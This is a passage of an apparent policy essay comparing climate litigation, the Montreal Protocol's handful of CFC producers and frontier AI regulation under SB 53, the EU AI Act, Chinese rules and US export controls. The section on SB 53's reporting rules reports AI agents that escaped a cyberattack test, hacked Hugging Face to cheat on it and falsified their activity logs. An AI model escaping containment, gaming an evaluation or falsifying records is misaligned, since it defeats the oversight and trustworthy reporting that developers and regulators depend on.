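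Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Its lawyer's main argument, as reported by Milieudefensie (2026), was that the appeal judges used a broad standard to find a duty but required scientific consensus on a percentage, a much narrower standard, to decide what the duty required. The court's independent adviser still has to give an opinion. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the opinion is expected by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of that year.

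The appeal judges remarked that Shell's investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but they did not have to decide the point. In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed another suit against Shell, this time over the company's plans to produce more gas (NL Times, *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production*, 2026).

Courts elsewhere are hearing related claims. *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) reports that a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields in a case against the state about environmental impact assessment. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) analyses that case.

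In the United States, local governments in Colorado want ExxonMobil and Suncor to pay towards the costs of heat, wildfires and floods. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 about whether federal law blocks such claims. It had not ruled by mid-October, when *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a post on a blog about Shell, described the case. One justice has withdrawn, and if the other eight split evenly, the claims can go ahead in Colorado but the ruling will not set a national precedent. Damages would not limit emissions directly, but a company that expected to pay them would have a reason to change its business.

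The International Court of Justice addressed companies through the duties of states. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, the United Nations General Assembly asked the court what international law requires of governments on climate change. The court's July 2025 opinion found that governments have less freedom under the Paris Agreement than many of them had argued. Each national contribution must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and all contributions together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments must make their best efforts to meet their targets but need not guarantee that they will, which is consistent with Bodansky's reading.

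The judges said these efforts include regulating private emitters. A company's emissions do not count as acts of the state, but a state may break international law if it fails to take adequate steps to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The judges mentioned fossil fuel exploration licences and fossil fuel subsidies as conduct that might put a state in breach. They also held that an injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing all the others, which matters when nearly two hundred states have contributed to the damage.

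The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion is only advisory, and the court can generally decide a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, observes that businesses carry out most of the activities that cause emissions but are not central to the opinion. According to CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries*, the opinion puts no duties on companies themselves and does not address whether a state must control what its companies do abroad. Eco-Business' *World's highest court says countries are obliged to regulate fossil fuel emissions* points out that investment treaties may also hinder governments that want to comply, because they protect foreign investors in fossil fuels.

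One court in The Hague has found that companies have a duty to act on climate change, and another has found that governments do, but neither set an emissions figure for any company or country. Under the Emissions Trading System, legislators can cap emissions from thousands of sites at once and adjust the cap as they learn. Litigation also depends on where a company can be sued. Shell moved its headquarters from the Netherlands to London in 2022, although the Dutch appeal went ahead.

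### Ozone and its few producers

The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are a better test than fossil fuels of what a treaty can do when there are few companies, because fossil fuels have too many producers and users. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, break down and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. As with carbon dioxide, the damage did not depend on which country had released the gas.

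Roughly twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. The largest, the American chemical company DuPont, produced about a quarter of the CFCs made worldwide and about half of those made in the United States. Four other companies made CFCs there. The American producers' main foreign rivals included ICI in Britain, Hoechst in Germany and Atochem in France.

The United States first acted alone, banning CFCs in 1978 as propellants in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could comply easily by switching to pumps or to other propellants, which were often cheaper. By 1980 American production of the two main CFCs was almost half below its 1974 peak, though much of that fall came before the ban, as consumers grew wary and companies such as S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs voluntarily. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but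 most of Europe took weaker measures. Domestic regulation ended the use that was easiest to replace in a few countries and delayed the growth of production by about a decade, but other uses kept growing, and by 1987 world production had nearly returned to its 1974 level.

DuPont and its competitors spent most of that decade opposing further controls. They argued that the science was uncertain. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 made new regulation unlikely, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. But in September 1986, an alliance of American producers and users announced that it would support international limits on the growth of CFC production.

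By then, British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, although nobody had yet proved its cause. An environmental group had also sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to decide on new rules, so American companies could face regulation that their European rivals would escape, whereas an international limit would bind them all. DuPont also said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained freely available.

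The importance of the commercial motive is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans wrongly suspected the Americans of having secret substitutes ready. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont nevertheless saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with more profitable products. DuPont's conduct suggests caution more than a master plan. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could afford to because CFCs supplied only about 2 percent of its revenue.

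### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze each industrialised country's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 percent and later 50 percent by the end of the 1990s. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The protocol set similar limits on production but allowed some extra to supply poorer countries.

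The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from customs records and the records of a few factories, without counting refrigerators. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each of the five CFC producers a quota based on its 1986 output and let the companies trade quotas. As quotas shrank, prices rose, and the thousands of businesses that used CFCs had to look for alternatives. The treaty affected these businesses through their suppliers, as a carbon tax on refineries would affect motorists.

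A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have built new factories and sold CFCs to everyone else. The protocol therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later restricted exports to them and trade in products that contained CFCs. Each country that joined shrank the market left to outsiders and made membership more valuable. The treaty would take effect only once countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to make cuts while most others waited.

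Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. Those with low consumption per person received ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed that industrialised countries would pay into a fund to cover the additional cost of switching from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later also paid for factory closures, including $150 million promised to China in 1999 for phasing out CFC production.

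The parties also tightened the limits as the science and substitutes improved. By 1992 industrialised countries had agreed to end CFC production by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Every UN member state has since joined, and the parties have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls.

### What the small number of companies did and did not solve

Having few producers made the rules easy to apply and the results easy to check. It also meant that the companies with the most to lose were the best equipped to make replacements, so when DuPont changed its mind, the opposition lost its strongest member. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. Putnam's domestic game had become easy to win, partly because DuPont no longer wanted to block the deal. An oil company asked to leave most of its reserves in the ground has no comparable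 product to sell instead. An AI developer could accept a duty to test its models, because it could still sell them afterwards, but pacing would require it to sell less capable models than it could build.

The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if it acted alone. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075. The benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. In Olson's terms, one member of the group gained enough to pay its whole share by itself. If the other parties also complied, the estimated benefit rose to about $3.6 trillion. The treaty was worth the additional $2 trillion or more to the United States because it covered factories in Europe and Asia that American law could not close.

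An agreement among the twenty or so existing producers would not have been enough either. CFCs were an old technology that other companies could learn to make, and Chinese and Indian manufacturers were already expanding. The industry could have had many more producers by 2000 than it had in 1987. Only governments could block newcomers' products at the border or pay for factories in poorer countries to close.

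Governments also had to make their own companies obey. In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the foam industry had been using the gas illegally. Only the Chinese government could send inspectors to the factories. It did so and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

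## What domestic law requires of frontier AI developers

Legislators who want to regulate frontier developers have to decide which companies to cover, what to require of them, who will check compliance, and how to punish violations. So far, US states have mostly required companies to disclose information. The European Union and China can also keep a product off their markets. The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement whose terms it has not published.

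### Three state laws

In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA archive's copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

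A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

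The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

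Only the state attorney general can seek a fine, and only from a large developer, so smaller developers have duties but face no fine for ignoring them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees who work on these risks can themselves sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this, including both thresholds. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm, which neither of the other states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

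| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

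New York exempts companies that only use another developer's model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that on paper the three state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

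Probably between five and ten companies meet both thresholds. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates all have enough revenue, or belong to groups that do. Amazon and Microsoft may also qualify, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may too if they have trained a large enough model. The number is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute a training run used.

### Companies write their own standards

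None of the three states tells a developer how safe its models must be. California's SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, and legislators removed a provision for audits starting in 2030 before they passed the bill. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which a company may sell a risky investment as long as it describes the risks honestly.

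A published framework binds the company that wrote it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of the first breach of SB 53. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company rated as high-risk, without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed this. To settle such a dispute, officials have to interpret a document that the accused company wrote. A company is also less likely to breach a framework that promises little, and SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

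Illinois's auditors will have the same difficulty. They will be able to tell whether a company followed its framework, but the law does not require them to judge whether the framework was good enough.

The case for starting with transparency is that legislators know too little to set standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": a premature rule may entrench the wrong practice, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

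### An incident outside the reporting rules

The first big test of SB 53 as a source of evidence came in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena recount in a legal commentary that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The models escaped from the test environment through a software flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that they attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

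In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic in scale. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This provision was arguably relevant because the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than honesty.

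Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These incidents did not trigger the law either, so the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after OpenAI and others opposed it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

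Newsom's administration published its own proposals on 18 November 2026. According to his office's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had already signed bills to create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, but the new powers would need further legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly once in office.

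### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. At the first level, any company that puts one on the European market must document how it works, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission treats the use of about 10^23 operations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a threshold low enough that dozens of companies may meet it.

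The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

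Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

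By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Most of their developers release several models, so the stricter duties probably apply to ten to twenty companies.

China began earlier and focused mainly on what AI systems might say. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information. The authorities can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

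Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video where these could mislead people, and add hidden marks to the files. Social media platforms must check for those marks.

Chinese officials had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and have added many more since, so the rules apply to far more companies than the eight or so leading Chinese developers. But the rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore test a dangerous model internally, as OpenAI did, without registering it under these rules. China's government has also published a safety framework that discusses loss of control, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

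### The American government's voluntary framework

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes how the process should work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic espionage agency, assesses how well a model under development can carry out cyberattacks. If the result meets classified criteria, the NSA designates the model a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". An earlier plan called for 90 days. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long a model may stay with these partners before general release.

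Participation is voluntary. The order cites no statute that would allow the president to require a licence, and it disclaims any intention to create such a requirement. The Just Security essay argues that leading developers may welcome the arrangement anyway, because they will help to design it and could use it to keep smaller competitors out. Olson's reasoning about lobbying supports the same conclusion. But the essay concedes that the order may achieve nothing.

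Officials can also pressure companies in other ways. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check which developers take part or what happens to a model that does badly. Probably only a few developers take part, because few companies build models with such advanced hacking skills.

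### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier developers by early December 2026. By July, two members, one from each party, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verifiers, and large developers would hire these verifiers to audit them.

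Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

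The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules. So far the three state laws on frontier developers differ little, and Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that other states will copy them. Newsom's proposals would increase the differences among the state laws.

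The dispute is therefore about whether federal law should set a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they cannot. Newsom wants a floor. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026), but Trump can veto their bills.

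### What a compute threshold misses

All three state laws depend on the figure of 10^26 operations, which may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

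*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to what SB 53 counts. It also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer after one sufficiently large training run, and the statute sets no date on which that status lapses. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models. The safety framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the transparency report is due when the company releases a new frontier model. Companies must also report incidents involving frontier models, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller models.

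Under SB 53, a developer that trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then five more from scratch with 8 × 10^25 each remains a frontier developer. However, it does not have to file a transparency report or incident report for any of the five, even if they are more capable than the first. The law does not cover a competitor that has trained only models of the smaller size. Anthropic publishes safety reports for its models anyway, but SB 53 would allow it to stop doing so for those below the threshold.

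SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader. They cover catastrophic risks from general-purpose models of any size that a frontier developer builds. An employee could therefore tell the attorney general about a danger from one of the five smaller models, although the company would not have to report it.

Lowering the threshold would create a different problem. Anthropic's draft bill uses 10^25 operations, as the EU does. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected that this was about a hundredth of the compute leading models use and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the claim about leading models, because most of Anthropic's recent models took less than a tenth of the compute Sacks attributed to them. His concern about smaller companies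 is more persuasive. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that the bill would eventually apply to much of Silicon Valley.

Better algorithms make both problems worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. If legislators kept lowering it to match, they would end up regulating hundreds of companies and lose the advantage of dealing with only a few. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that more than 200 models will exceed even the present threshold by 2030.

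### Other ways to choose the companies

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both tests are also sensible for judging the alternatives.

Revenue does well on both, since accountants already check it. But it indicates only whether a company can afford to comply. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could build a dangerous model while earning no revenue. New York's legislators originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a company qualified if it spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, including more than $5 million on one of them. This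 definition would have covered such a start-up, but the amended law uses revenue, as California's does.

According to JD Supra, the original New York text also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities. SB 53 does not mention it, though distillation is an obvious way to build a capable model below a compute threshold.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger. The NSA uses one, and the Commission can consider capabilities when it designates a model. However, a company cannot be sure of the result before training, and the OpenAI incident showed that models may try to cheat. Testers may also miss a model's capabilities.

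A legislator could instead regulate the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that a law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development. Many important practices, such as security against theft and the handling of internal experiments, belong to the company more than to any one model. Such a law would automatically cover the five smaller models in the example above.

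A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would cover companies that meet its size criteria and control a system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would set. The size criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, training runs above 10^26 operations and more than 500 employees working on AI.

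A duty on the whole company seems the best fit for an industry with so few leading developers. But it imposes the same rules on a company's harmless models, so a regulator would also need a capability test to decide which models to inspect closely.

### Few companies to inspect, but no tonne of carbon

An AI regulator would have far fewer places to visit than an emissions regulator. A hundred inspectors would each have to cover about 87 of the EU's 8,704 industrial installations, but with ten AI developers to inspect instead, ten inspectors could work full-time at each company. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

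But the inspectors could not make a simple comparison, as the Dutch regulator does between a refinery's emissions and its allowances, because AI risk has no unit like the tonne. Companies are still proposing what to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses.

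Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to help set common limits. Pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

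Without a unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide, an AI regulator cannot easily set a cap and let companies trade permits under it. It would work more like an aviation or drug regulator, reviewing test results and deciding whether a product is safe enough. It would need experts whom the companies also want to hire.

### Duties a country can enforce alone

A government can fully enforce a duty if the company is within its reach and officials can tell whether the company has complied. California can require OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, to publish documents, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Illinois can require an audit, and China can keep an unregistered chatbot from its public. Under the powers Newsom proposes, California could also order a developer to switch off a closed model, but the order would not remove copies of an open-weight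 model from other people's computers. The state could in principle cap recursive self-improvement at laboratories in the state, but officials would need a reliable way to measure how much of the research was being done by AI.

Most current American duties only require developers to disclose information. Having to publish a transparency report, report an incident or give the government 30 days of access does not limit what a company may build. Disclosure can still change a company's behaviour, since customers, investors and legislators may react to what they learn. But a company that honestly reports a serious risk has complied with SB 53 if its framework allows it to proceed.

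The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The Commission's strongest sanction is to exclude a model from Europe, but an American company could still train that model or use it at home. The state laws are also hard to enforce abroad. A Chinese developer with a large enough model and Californian users has the same duties as OpenAI, but California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States.

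## Whether governments can control the AI companies

California's rule that developers must report incidents is useful only if OpenAI and its rivals obey it. Some political scientists and lawyers doubt that governments will keep their authority over the largest technology companies. If they are right, having only a dozen developers to regulate helps little, because each might be strong enough to refuse to comply.

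### The technopolar argument

The political scientist Ian Bremmer set out the best-known version of this view in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021). Scholars call a world with one dominant state unipolar and a world with two bipolar. Bremmer called the emerging order technopolar because he thought a few technology companies had become powers in their own right. He argued that they exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space because they set the rules there. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without an order from a court or legislature.

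Bremmer applied the argument to AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), which he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They argued that AI develops too quickly for ordinary lawmaking and that private companies control most of it. They therefore wanted governments to bring the companies into international negotiations and even have them sign the agreements. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he was proposing a role for companies like his own. The proposal would also abandon the usual practice of making treaties only between states.

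Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made a related argument in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). He thought the focus on rivalry between the United States and China obscured a growing imbalance between public governance and private control, in which a few companies have influence comparable to that of states.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (October 2026) refines this view. It argues that states still have formidable powers to coerce companies, because they can close markets, cut off chips and impose penalties, but that the companies make the technical decisions and employ the people who understand them. The paper cites the Global Digital Compact, adopted by UN members in 2024, in which governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. It also notes how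 easily a state can give up its power. The Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them.

Critics reply that corporations are not new sovereigns. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, replied to Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states would remain the stronger party. A company's staff, servers and bank accounts are on some government's territory, and it needs that government's courts to enforce its contracts. Bremmer's examples are also weaker than they look. In January 2021, Facebook and Amazon used discretion that American law had left to them, and that legislators could have narrowed, rather than defying an order.

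A better test is a case where a government tells an AI company to do something the company does not want to do. Two such cases occurred in the United States in 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Shortly before mid-June 2026, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The workaround let users have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and common to other models. The administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

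On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would now need a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

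Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department on 15 June to negotiate. Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter the same day. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter warning the department that this new use of export controls raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

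Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and future releases of the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

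On Tuesday 30 June the department withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The German broadcaster DW adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them before they caused harm. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

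### A doubtful law that worked

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian products that also have military uses. The department can use the act to tell a company privately that certain transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials send these "is informed" letters fairly often, typically to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule about products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

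Mayer Brown points out that this went far beyond earlier practice. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export laws, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing laws did not cover it. The rule on military intelligence concerns a few named countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners.

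An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

This is strong evidence that AI companies have not become too powerful for governments to control. A cabinet secretary sent Anthropic a single letter, on doubtful authority, and the company took two of the world's most capable models off the market the same day. Anthropic had turned down an earlier request but obeyed the order. A court might eventually have ruled for the company, but a business that can't sell its newest products while it waits has good reason to settle first.

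The episode also supports Chesterman's refinement. Officials learned about the flaw from one AI company and then had to discuss the remedy with another. Their legal tool was crude, because a rule about foreigners also took the models away from Americans. Transformer argues that cutting off Americans was the purpose, and objects that the government acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had to fix. Because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, nobody could be sure that the order was about safety.

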